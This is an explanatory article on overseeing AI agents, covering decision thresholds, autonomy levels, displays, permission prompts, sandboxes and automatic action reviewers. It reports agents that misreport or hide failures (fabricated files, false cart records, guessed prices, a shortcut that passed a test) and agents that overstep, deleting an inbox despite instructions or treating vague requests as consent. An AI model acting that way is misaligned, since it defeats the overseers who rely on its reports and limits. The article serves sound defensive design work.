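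In Horvitz's notation, G is a goal the user may have, E is the evidence (here, the text of the email) and p(G|E) is the probability of G given E. A means acting, D means starting a dialogue, and ¬ means "not". Each outcome has a utility u between 0 and 1. The numbers below are invented.

| Program's choice | User has the goal | User does not have the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Act | u(A,G) = 1 | u(A,¬G) = 0 |
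| Ask | u(D,G) = 0.9 | u(D,¬G) = 0.8 |
| Do nothing | u(¬A,G) = 0.4 | u(¬A,¬G) = 1 |

The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With r as shorthand for p(G|E), the two formulas are:

Acting: r × u(A,G) + (1 − r) × u(A,¬G)

Doing nothing: r × u(¬A,G) + (1 − r) × u(¬A,¬G)

The formula for asking has the same form, with D in place of A. The program should make the choice with the highest expected utility. If it can only act or do nothing, the two are equal at the threshold

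p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / {[u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)]}.

The first bracket is the harm of acting when the user doesn't want it, and the last is the benefit of acting when they do. With these numbers, p* is 1/1.6, or 62.5%. Adding the option to ask replaces this threshold with two. The program should do nothing if the probability that the user wants the action is below about 29%, ask if it is between 29% and 89%, and act if it is above 89%.

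The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action does more harm then, and falls when the user is in a hurry and would lose more if the program did nothing. Horvitz also recommended that a program do less when it is uncertain. If LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it showed the relevant week. The shop's agent could similarly list the codes it would delete without deleting them.

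*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends this rule to language-model agents and adds "assist", which covers suggestions and drafts the user can reject. It also warns against treating a lack of authorisation as just another downside, because a large enough benefit would outweigh it. If the shopkeeper has forbidden changes to tonight's sale codes, the harness should block them however confident the agent is.

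### When a question is worth the interruption

The shopkeeper's goal is clear, but the agent may choose the wrong rows. A simpler version of the rule covers this case. Let p be the chance that an action is right, L the loss if it is wrong, c the cost of asking and q the chance that the user catches a wrong action when asked. Acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. Asking costs c, plus the loss from wrong actions that the user misses, which is (1 − p)(1 − q)L. Acting is therefore cheaper when

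(1 − p)qL < c, or p > 1 − c/(qL).

Suppose a question takes half a minute, a wrong deletion wastes an hour and the user catches every mistake. The agent should act alone only if p exceeds 1 − 0.5/60, or 99.2%. But people miss many mistakes. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), q was only 0.136, which would lower the threshold to about 93.9%.

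The threshold is lower because the user misses most mistakes, not because the action is safer. At 99.2%, acting alone has an expected loss of half a minute. At 93.9%, acting alone and asking each have an expected loss of 3.7 minutes. When review is weak, the developer has to make mistakes rarer or easier to reverse. The table gives the expected loss in minutes for three designs.

| Design | Act alone | Ask, q = 0.136 | Ask, q = 1 |
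|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent deletion (p = 0.95, L = 60) | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Deletion the user can undo (p = 0.95, L = 5) | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Permanent deletion by a well-tested function (p = 0.999, L = 60) | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

The loss is five minutes only if someone notices the mistake quickly. Restoring the codes the next morning would not bring back the customers who left at the checkout.

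The formula also assumes that users never refuse good actions. If they wrongly refuse 3% of them and each refusal wastes ten minutes, the threshold with a perfect reviewer falls from 99.2% to 98.7%. It further assumes that stopping a wrong action takes no more time, although someone still has to do the job properly. Averages are a poor guide to rare disasters, since a shop might survive a hundred one-hour losses but not the loss of its whole customer database.

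The hardest value to obtain is p. The shop's agent had no evidence that its query was wrong, so its own estimate of p would probably have been high. Past results for the same kind of action are better evidence, but to show with 95% confidence that p exceeds 99.2%, the developer would need about 360 independent successes in a row, under conditions like those the agent will meet in use.

The agent may be able to look up the missing fact instead of sending a yes-or-no request. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses an agent that cannot continue until it has one piece of information. Another search is worthwhile if its burden is less than its chance of success multiplied by the burden of asking, including the wait for an answer. If asking and waiting together are equivalent to a one-minute delay, a six-second search is worthwhile when it has more than a 10% chance of success. When asking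 is only a small burden, the agent should ask immediately and keep searching while it waits. But a search can return the wrong fact. If the shop's agent checked the server's settings, it would find UTC, which is not the time zone of the expiry column.

Errors also accumulate over long tasks. If each of 30 steps has a 99.2% chance of being right, the whole task has only a 79% chance, assuming that errors are independent. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) point out that Horvitz's rule covers single decisions, while an early mistake in a long task can spoil every later step. They watched eight people supervise agents. When something went wrong, participants typically read the history from the beginning, found the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the work from there. The researchers used this pattern to calculate where to place checks to minimize the expected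 total time.

They then tested the method with 48 people. Intermediate checks reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. For the shop, a check fits naturally after the agent has selected the rows and before it changes any of them.

### Sorting actions before the agent runs

Developers won't estimate p and L for every tool call, but they can sort actions in advance by whether they are reversible, affect other people, spend money or expose private data, and by how clear the user's intention is. These are possible defaults for the shop.

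| Action | Main consideration | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Read the table of discount codes | Changes nothing and contains no customer data | Act |
| Deactivate a code, keeping the row | The shopkeeper can reactivate it | Act, then report |
| Delete rows permanently | Nobody can reverse it without a backup | Ask, or remove the tool |
| Email customers about a sale | Reaches other people and cannot be unsent | Ask, showing the text and recipients |
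| Refund an order | Spends money | Act below a set amount, with a daily total |
| Send customer addresses to an outside service | Exposes private data | Block |
| Remove codes that "hardly anyone used" | The request is ambiguous | Ask what number counts as "hardly anyone" |

Claude Code already uses a version of this sorting. According to Anthropic, its automatic safety review skips a fixed list of tools that can't modify anything, such as those for reading and searching files. Reading can still do harm, because whatever the agent reads may end up in a later message. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, describe a "watch mode" that OpenAI's Operator uses on sensitive sites such as banks and email. The user must supervise, and Operator stops taking its regular screenshots. They warn that people who are told to watch may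 not pay attention.

A tool's name is rarely enough to classify an action. The same database tool can read one row or delete 200. Sending code to a private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one may leak secrets. The harness therefore has to check the inputs and the destination. It also has to keep running totals, because a limit of $20 per refund would still allow 200 refunds totaling $4,000.

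A single job can contain actions from several rows of the table. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes an agent that tidies an inbox. It sorts and archives 500 emails without asking, then pauses to show the user which mailing lists they have not opened in six months and asks which to unsubscribe from. The user makes one decision about a short list instead of 500 decisions about individual emails.

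### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have long ranked automation on scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for controlling undersea vehicles remotely. To classify company-built agents, it adopts the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by the user's role. The right-hand column applies these levels to the shop.

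| Level | User's role | What happens in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The shopkeeper does the clean-up and asks the agent for help with particular steps |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the work, and the shopkeeper can edit the plan or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the shopkeeper for facts and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is blocked or needs consent for a consequential action |
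| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the shopkeeper can only read the log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before each action, while one that can only use a calculator can safely run all day without supervision. They recommend level 1 for high-stakes expert work and level 4 for tasks with many minor decisions. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, with possible exceptions for closed test environments and for work so complex that human intervention would make the results worse.

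For the shop, the difference between levels 3 and 4 matters most. In one example, a level 3 agent asks what the user wants from a report, while a level 4 agent chooses a format and asks the user to confirm it. The shopkeeper could easily answer "Which time zone do these expiry times use?" but might approve "Delete 200 expired codes?" without checking. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code fit this, since users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to run single actions, though plans may simply contain more to disagree with. A level 3 agent also has to recognise that it lacks a fact, which the shop's agent failed to do.

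For the shop, setting a level for each kind of action is more useful than setting one for the whole agent. The shopkeeper can be an observer when the agent reads the table, a consultant when a request is vague, and an approver before the agent emails customers. For testing, Feng and colleagues propose starting with no human help and adding help until the agent reaches a required success rate. That measures how much help the agent needs to finish its tasks, but a developer must separately consider the damage it could do when it fails.

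### How users change their supervision with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervised Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

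This is plausible, but the data has other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who disliked the tool may have left before reaching 750 sessions. The figures also don't show whether the interruptions came in time to prevent harm. Anthropic uses the findings to argue against rules requiring human approval for every action, but it sells the tool and benefits from fewer interruptions. Since August 2026, new sessions on most of its individual and team plans have started with automatic review instead of manual approval, so the share of sessions without manual approval is probably very different now.

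The agent also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request and 11% to get approval for an action. Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

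A separate sample covered 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, so an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would ask about once in 125 calls. The estimate is rough, because Claude classified the calls and nearly half of them were for software engineering. Some kind of human involvement was less common in complex work (67% of calls) than in the simplest tasks (87%).

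### When a fixed workflow is better

If the developer can write down the steps before the job starts, as with the nightly removal of expired codes, a workflow avoids most of these decisions. Approving that job by hand would take half a minute a night, or about three hours a year, and the shopkeeper would probably soon stop reading the list, so it is better to review the query once. A mistake in the query would repeat every night, so the workflow should deactivate codes instead of deleting them, and stop if it finds far more expired codes than usual.

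A workflow suits jobs that repeat, follow the same path each time and could do serious damage. It is a poor choice when the next step depends on the result of the previous one, as in tracing why a customer's code was refused.

The shop needs both the workflow and the agent. The workflow can handle the nightly clean-up, and the agent can handle unusual requests using a few tested functions, including one that deactivates codes. As with Maes's CD seller, the agent chooses how to do the job within limits set by its owner. If a request needs a permanent deletion, the agent can write the query and leave it for the developer to check and run.

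## Showing users what the agent plans, does and has done

An agent that stays within sensible limits can still choose the wrong rows, and then the shopkeeper has to notice the mistake. In the original run, the closing message said that the agent had removed 200 expired codes, with no hint of a mistake. A message of about the same length, "40 of these expire tonight at 23:59, Los Angeles time", would have revealed it.

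A tool can show such a line before the agent acts, while it works or after it finishes. The table gives a possible display for each moment, assuming nobody has caught the mistake earlier.

| Moment | First screen | One click away |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Delete 200 codes that expired before 01:00 on 1 December. Assumes that expiry times are in UTC. 40 of the codes expire tonight, Los Angeles time. | Name, expiry time and last use of each code; the exact query |
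| During | Choosing codes to delete. 200 selected, none deleted yet. Unresolved: the expiry column has no time zone. | The codes selected so far; each tool call and its result |
| After | 200 codes deleted, 40 of them before their expiry in Los Angeles. No errors. Checked: number of rows deleted. Not checked: whether customers were still using any code. | The deleted rows; the evidence for each statement; the agent's explanation; the full log |

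### Why logs and summaries both fail

A developer tracing a fault needs the whole log, but a user rarely has time to read it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a team of five agents that had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a user would spend half an hour reading it to check an answer of two city names.

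Summaries are quicker to read, but they can leave things out or get them wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research tool whose agent operates a web browser. Magentic-UI shows an editable plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer. Participants ran three tasks at once. Among finished attempts, the person and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve comparisons of aquarium ticket prices.

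In the faulty pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. In the aquarium task, the agent often failed to find the youth ticket price and estimated one. This happened in six attempts, and only three of the participants noticed.

The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, because it left the residents' box on the aquarium's website unticked, and this affected the price. Only two people noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. A log of actions doesn't include a box that the agent left alone, so a display also has to list the choices the agent made by default.

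### Records and the model's own account

An agent's screen mixes text from the harness, which records each tool call and its result, with the model's explanations and summaries. The two can look identical. For example, the model might write "Deleted 200 expired codes" when the database confirmed only that 200 codes were deleted. The model concluded that the codes had expired, but a user who knows that the count came from the database may assume that the whole sentence did.

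A model's account of its own actions can be false, so Passi and Singh call it a poor substitute for an audit. Feng and colleagues reviewed 22 agent systems and found that showing thoughts, plans and actions was a common design pattern, so users will often see such accounts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files.

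A tool can put the model's words under a heading such as "Agent's explanation" and link every recorded fact to its log entry. If a second model shortens the log, its summary should go under the same heading. A green tick should appear only when code has run a check and the check has passed, because a tick that only repeats the model's claim looks just as convincing.

Records can also be wrong, as with the editing tool that reported success without changing any files. So after an important change, the harness can read the database again and show what it now contains. For the shop, this would confirm that 200 rows were gone, but not that they were the right ones.

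### Before the agent acts

Magentic-UI lets users change the agent's plan before work starts. In Cocoa, another research system, the plan is a list of steps that users can reorder, rewrite or delete. But the shopkeeper would find nothing to correct in the plan "find the expired codes, delete them, report the result", because every step is sensible and the mistake is in how the agent carries out the first one.

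People tend to accept the plans that agents show them. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A study by He and colleagues found that plausible but flawed plans easily misled users. A useful plan therefore also states which records the agent will touch, what the plan assumes and what effects to expect.

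The agent can't state the effects until it has looked at the data. In the shop, it should first run the query that selects the codes, which changes nothing, and then present a plan listing the 200 names and expiry times. If the shopkeeper removes the 40 sale codes from the plan, the harness should pass the remaining 160 straight to the deletion function, so the model doesn't have to work out again which codes to keep.

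Users also change their minds once they see what is available. Several of Magentic-UI's users added dishes to their order after reading the menu. Others approved of the agent revising its plan when it met an obstacle, but three asked for a clearer view of what had changed. A revised plan should therefore mark its changes, so that users notice any new assumption among the steps they have already read.

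### While the agent works

During the run, the user needs to know what the agent is working on and whether to let it continue. The current step, the affected objects, a count of completed items and any unresolved doubts are usually enough for the first screen. The count should come from the harness. The model can report doubts, but the shop's agent had none, so showing "no open questions" would have falsely reassured the user. Code can raise some doubts without the model, for instance when a query compares a column with no time zone to the server's clock.

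A specialist may need to see an agent's results in terms of the subject being studied. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that tests agents on data about walking fruit flies. One researcher checks an analysis by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines don't, an earlier step has gone wrong. The plot takes seconds to read, but it can still look plausible when every label is off by one video frame. That can happen when an agent passes data between Python, which numbers items from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one.

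#### The dispute over Claude Code's file names

In early 2026 Anthropic removed some of this information from Claude Code's default display. *Claude Code Update Removes File Path Visibility, Sparking User Backlash* (WXLCKNO) traces the change to version 2.1.20, which replaced the names of files and search patterns with lines such as "Read 3 files" and "Searched for 1 pattern". Users were arguing with the company in public by 18 February, when Sawers (2026) described the change in *Claude Code hid file-access data*.

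They objected mainly because file names let them catch mistakes early. One chief technology officer explained on the forum Hacker News that files containing the word "payment" might belong to different parts of a business. If the officer saw in the first three seconds that the agent had opened the right ones, they could move on to other work. Another user asked what anyone was supposed to do with the information that the agent had read two files.

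Boris Cherny replied for Anthropic that agents now ran for minutes, hours or even days, and that their output could overwhelm people in a text terminal. Staff had used the new display for over a month before its release, and he wrote that most users preferred it, though he gave no figures. He admitted that the company had "missed the mark for a subset of our users". Anthropic changed an existing setting, verbose mode, but did not bring the names back by default. Cherny explained in the same thread that verbose mode now showed full file paths, with further detail available through a keyboard shortcut. He also promised better output from subagents in the next release.

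Some users still wanted a separate switch. One suggested renaming the changed feature, because in their own work, changing what a button did confused fewer users when the button also got a new name. A blind user who listens to the terminal through a screen reader explained that they have to hear every line in order, while sighted people can skip the ones they don't want. The change had left this user with a choice between "no information" and "all information".

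Anthropic was right that people can't read everything a long-running agent prints. But hiding file names saves little space, and it removes the part of the line a user can act on. It would have been better to keep the names on the first screen and put the files' contents one click away. For very long runs, the tool could group the names by folder.

Whether to show the model's reasoning is harder to decide. In a later comment, bcherny said that Claude Code now hid it by default because most people didn't look at it, and that skipping the reasoning summaries made the tool respond faster. Users can turn it back on. One person in the earlier thread had relied on the reasoning to notice when the agent planned to look something up and then didn't. Reasoning is poor evidence of what an agent did, but it can still help users spot problems early.

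Other makers have received similar complaints. *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat* (2026), a user's post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, reports that file names disappeared once the agent had finished reading, and a reply acknowledged the problem. A later complaint there, *Code changes made when building a plan are hidden in chat* (2026), was that edits were collapsed behind a line showing only how long the agent had worked.

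#### Taking part in each step

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) describe PISTA, a research add-in they built for Microsoft Excel that does more than show the agent's progress. They first tried a simpler version with eight people, who liked following the agent step by step but found very small steps tedious. Highlighting every changed cell did not help them much because it did not show how the agent had calculated the values. Five of the eight hesitated to correct a step because they couldn't predict how the change would affect later steps.

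PISTA pauses only when the agent changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause, it shows the formula, the cells it reads, the cells it fills and an explanation. The user can ask a question, correct that step or continue. If a correction affects later steps, PISTA reruns them as a new branch and keeps the old version for comparison.

Sixteen people then did one financial task with PISTA and another with a basic agent that made all its changes at once and wrote a summary. They completed 53% of the subtasks with PISTA and 50% with the basic agent. The average number of problems found per session was 2.12 with PISTA and 1.75 without it, but these counts include problems that the tool itself pointed out. Sabouri and colleagues don't report either difference as statistically significant. They did find a significant difference in understanding, as participants'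 explanations of what the agent had done contained an average of 4.38 relevant points with PISTA and 2.94 without it.

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that participants caught errors which a later review would have missed, and participants did describe such cases. One said the walkthrough drew attention to a formatting rule they wouldn't have thought to check, and another said a result would have been zero if they hadn't gone back. But nobody reviewed the same finished spreadsheets with the same formulas and explanations on display, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from taking part and how much from seeing more. One participant also felt less need to check thoroughly because they trusted PISTA more, which is worrying because people using it completed about half of the work correctly.

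PISTA's most useful idea for other tools may be what Sabouri and colleagues call a "semantic diff", which shows the rule behind a set of changes. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user can check the formula instead of every cell. In the shop, the rule would be "expired before 01:00 on 1 December". A shopkeeper reading this at 17:00 on 30 November could see that the cut-off was in the future. The display must give the actual time, because "expired before now" would look correct.

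### After the agent finishes

A result screen should show failures and skipped work first, then the changes and the checks the software ran. Each claim should link to its evidence. Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of an output to see the steps that produced it.

They also describe a correct result that came from a bad method. An agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic test. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's procedure. A result screen that showed "based on 1 fly" would have made the shortcut obvious.

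Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways of summarising finished work. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether Magentic-UI's answers were correct.

| Summary | Wrong answers identified | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links to supporting screenshots | 52% | 390 seconds |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 525 seconds |

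Each design came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had seemed to follow a reasonable process, as the shop's agent did. This may be why the flowchart did worst.

For a third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to Magentic-UI's ordinary log and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this new display and four with the ordinary log. They were right 37 times out of 48 with the new display and 35 times with the ordinary log. When they correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary log. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary log. With so few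 participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the 95% interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero.

The researchers suspect that green ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. They had prepared the ticks by hand to match the agent's own record, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded it as met. Actually checking each requirement before ticking it might give a better result, but the study did not test that.

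### Whether better displays can make supervision work

Samir Passi argues that today's transparency does not serve the people who have to supervise agents. In his 2025 position paper, *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem*, he concluded that effective oversight of agents is not currently feasible. He and Singh explain why in *The Oversight Fallacy*. Users can step in effectively only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and have some control over it. Companies find it easier to add a pause button or a confirmation prompt than to give a usable account of the agent's work. They also tend to display whatever the software can readily produce, such as a scrolling log of tool calls, which does little to help a user notice that the agent has kept a false fact from a search result.

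Users then take the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing. Passi and Singh ask for transparency that is "actionable, not exhaustive", meaning a few signs of trouble that appear while the user can still act. An expert on a high-stakes task would get detailed records, while a beginner would get simple alerts. Passi and Singh draw on interviews and fieldwork, including close observation of one laboratory, so they can explain how supervision can fail but not how often it does.

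Mitchell, Passi and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs would only partly fix this problem, because using agents wears down the attention and skill people need to benefit from them, and because an explanation can make people trust a wrong result. They add that a better interface alone can't fully prevent people from tiring of approving requests during a long session. The Magentic-UI results support the point about trust, while PISTA's results show that a display can improve understanding.

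A better reply is that software can do more of the checking itself. People did badly when they had to find a small error among many plausible steps, and the line about the 40 codes requires no such search. But someone has to decide to calculate that number, and a developer who had thought about the shop's time zone would already have corrected the column description. The most valuable warnings therefore work even if nobody predicted the particular mistake. One is to show the actual cut-off time. Another is to show when customers last used each affected code, because "customers used 31 of these codes today" would alarm the shopkeeper whatever the cause.

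Such warnings require a record to compare with the agent's action. In the aquarium task, the harness could have searched for the youth price in the pages the agent opened and marked it "not found in any source". It could not have known that the family lived in Washington, so the screen would still have needed to list that assumption, and the user would still have needed to read it.

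## Designing permission requests that stop harmful actions

A warning about the 40 live codes protects the shop only if the agent waits for an answer and the shopkeeper reads the warning before replying. People quickly approve most permission requests. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes a week's use of the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The agent paused for permission on 15.8% of its tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of these requests. In 13.4% of sessions, users had turned approvals off from the start.

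If one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them, so a high approval rate is not in itself a fault. But somebody who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may approve the harmful one too, a problem developers call approval fatigue. Other designs try to avoid it by leaving some decisions to rules, a second model or the operating system.

### Four ways to control an agent's actions

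| Design | How it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for each action | The harness pauses and runs the action only if the user approves | The user approves without reading, or can't tell what the action will do |
| Standing rules | Someone decides in advance to allow, refuse or ask about a kind of action | The rule is too broad, or it puts the decision off until later |
| Automatic action review | A second model allows or blocks each proposed action | The model misjudges what the user agreed to |
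| Sandbox | The operating system limits the files and network addresses that any action can reach | The limits block legitimate work, or the harm happens inside them |

Products usually combine several of these designs. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined 21 research proposals and five commercial agents, and found that the commercial agents often left users to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review with little transparency or control.

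Asking the user to approve each action lets them block harmful ones, but the prompt often gives them too little information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files or had flaws that could lead to misuse. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, and in 80, users had let the agent act without asking.

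Standing rules let users answer a permission request once instead of every time. In Claude Code, users can set rules to allow or refuse the use of particular tools, commands and folders, or to require a prompt first. Such rules tend to become too broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. A few of these rules allowed every command, and many more were so broad that Anthropic considers them practically equivalent to allowing every command.

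Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how Claude Code automatically reviews an agent's actions. Read-only tools and edits inside the project folder skip the review. For everything else, a model first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, with a bias towards blocking. If the first decision is to block, the model reviews the action again with more careful reasoning. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

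On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the fast check alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the full review that follows it wrongly blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases of overreach, the full review missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the fast check. With so few cases, the full review's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the model treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history.

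The reviewer doesn't read tool results either, because they may contain hostile text. In the shop example, it would read the shopkeeper's request and the deletion command, but not the 200 rows that the database returned. It might block the deletion because it is irreversible, but it could not detect that the rows included tonight's sale codes.

A sandbox limits which files and network locations an agent can access, instead of judging each action. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user sets these limits in advance and the operating system enforces them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. But Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox was a poor fit. Some sandboxes blocked ordinary tests and builds, and users who kept getting requests to run commands outside them eventually turned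 them off. In other cases, the agent deleted project files that the sandbox had to let it edit. A sandbox could confine the shop's agent to the shop's database, but it wouldn't protect the 40 sale codes stored there.

In OpenAI's Codex, the agent works inside a sandbox and needs approval only to go beyond it. A separate agent can judge these requests based on the user's intention, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it changes who decides but not the sandbox's limits.

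### Instructions and enforced rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was text in the context, which the model could fail to follow. If the harness enforces the rule in software outside the model, it holds the deletion until it is approved, whatever the model does.

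Zhong and colleagues counted 38 reports in which a model ignored an instruction and 28 in which compaction had removed one. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it can't follow one that is no longer in its context.

Some protections fall between an instruction and a rule enforced by software. Claude Code's reviewer has a list of things it should never approve, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. The list is firmer than an ordinary instruction, but a model still has to recognise the action. If the agent's database account can read and deactivate codes but not delete them, no model has to make that judgement. A developer can check whether software enforces a rule by removing the instruction, requesting the forbidden action on a test copy and seeing whether the database still blocks it.

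An enforced rule can still contain a mistake. If the developer had written a rule against deleting live codes, and the rule compared the expiry column with the server's clock, it would have allowed all 200 deletions.

### What users say they do with prompts

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share was almost as high among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) as among everyone else (67%). Wu and colleagues point out that a reviewer can return to a code change later, while someone approving an action has to interrupt other work to predict its effect, which may never appear in the code.

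Knowing about the risks did not seem to make people more careful. Of those aware of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited the agent's actions.

These habits are self-reported, and the researchers discarded about two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished suspiciously fast. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without looking closely can also be sensible.

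People check some permission requests more closely than others. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully and 33.6% had become less careful over time. But 76.6% checked more closely when the agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. A tool can take advantage of this by not burying important requests among routine ones.

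### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that compared people to Claude Code's automatic reviewer, which it calls a classifier. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

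Anthropic reports that people blocked 143 of the commands and the classifier blocked 937. The classifier alone blocked 800 and people alone blocked six, so both blocked the other 137.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the harmful commands, and the classifier caught 89%. People blocked only 6 of the 116 harmful commands that the classifier allowed, or 5%. They would have blocked about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands that were hard for the classifier were apparently hard for people too. Asking a person to approve everything the classifier allowed would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and it would have brought back nearly all the permission prompts.

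People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue is a plausible explanation, but testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the beginning. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command.

Fatigue may also help explain why Claude Code users refuse 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for single actions, since users reviewing a plan make one decision about many actions.

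The testers in the experiment worked in an unfamiliar environment and had nothing of their own to lose. A developer might look harder at a command that could destroy a year of their work. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the 1,053 trials reveal less about the classifier than trials of 1,053 different commands would.

The most important omission is the false block rate, because a classifier that blocked every action would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier 0.4% came from different actions and an earlier version of the reviewer, so it can't be paired with the 89%. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, had at least one blocked action in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the reviewer works without slowing legitimate tasks, but it doesn't report how many of those blocks were correct.

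When harmful actions are rare, most blocks can be mistakes even if the false block rate is low. If 10 of 10,000 proposed actions are harmful, then at the earlier rates of 17% for misses and 0.4% for false blocks, the reviewer would stop about eight harmful actions and about 40 acceptable ones. About five of every six blocks would be mistakes. That is tolerable if the agent can find another way to do the job, but not if every block ends the session.

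Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, with a model grading the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. For example, people changing live systems may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

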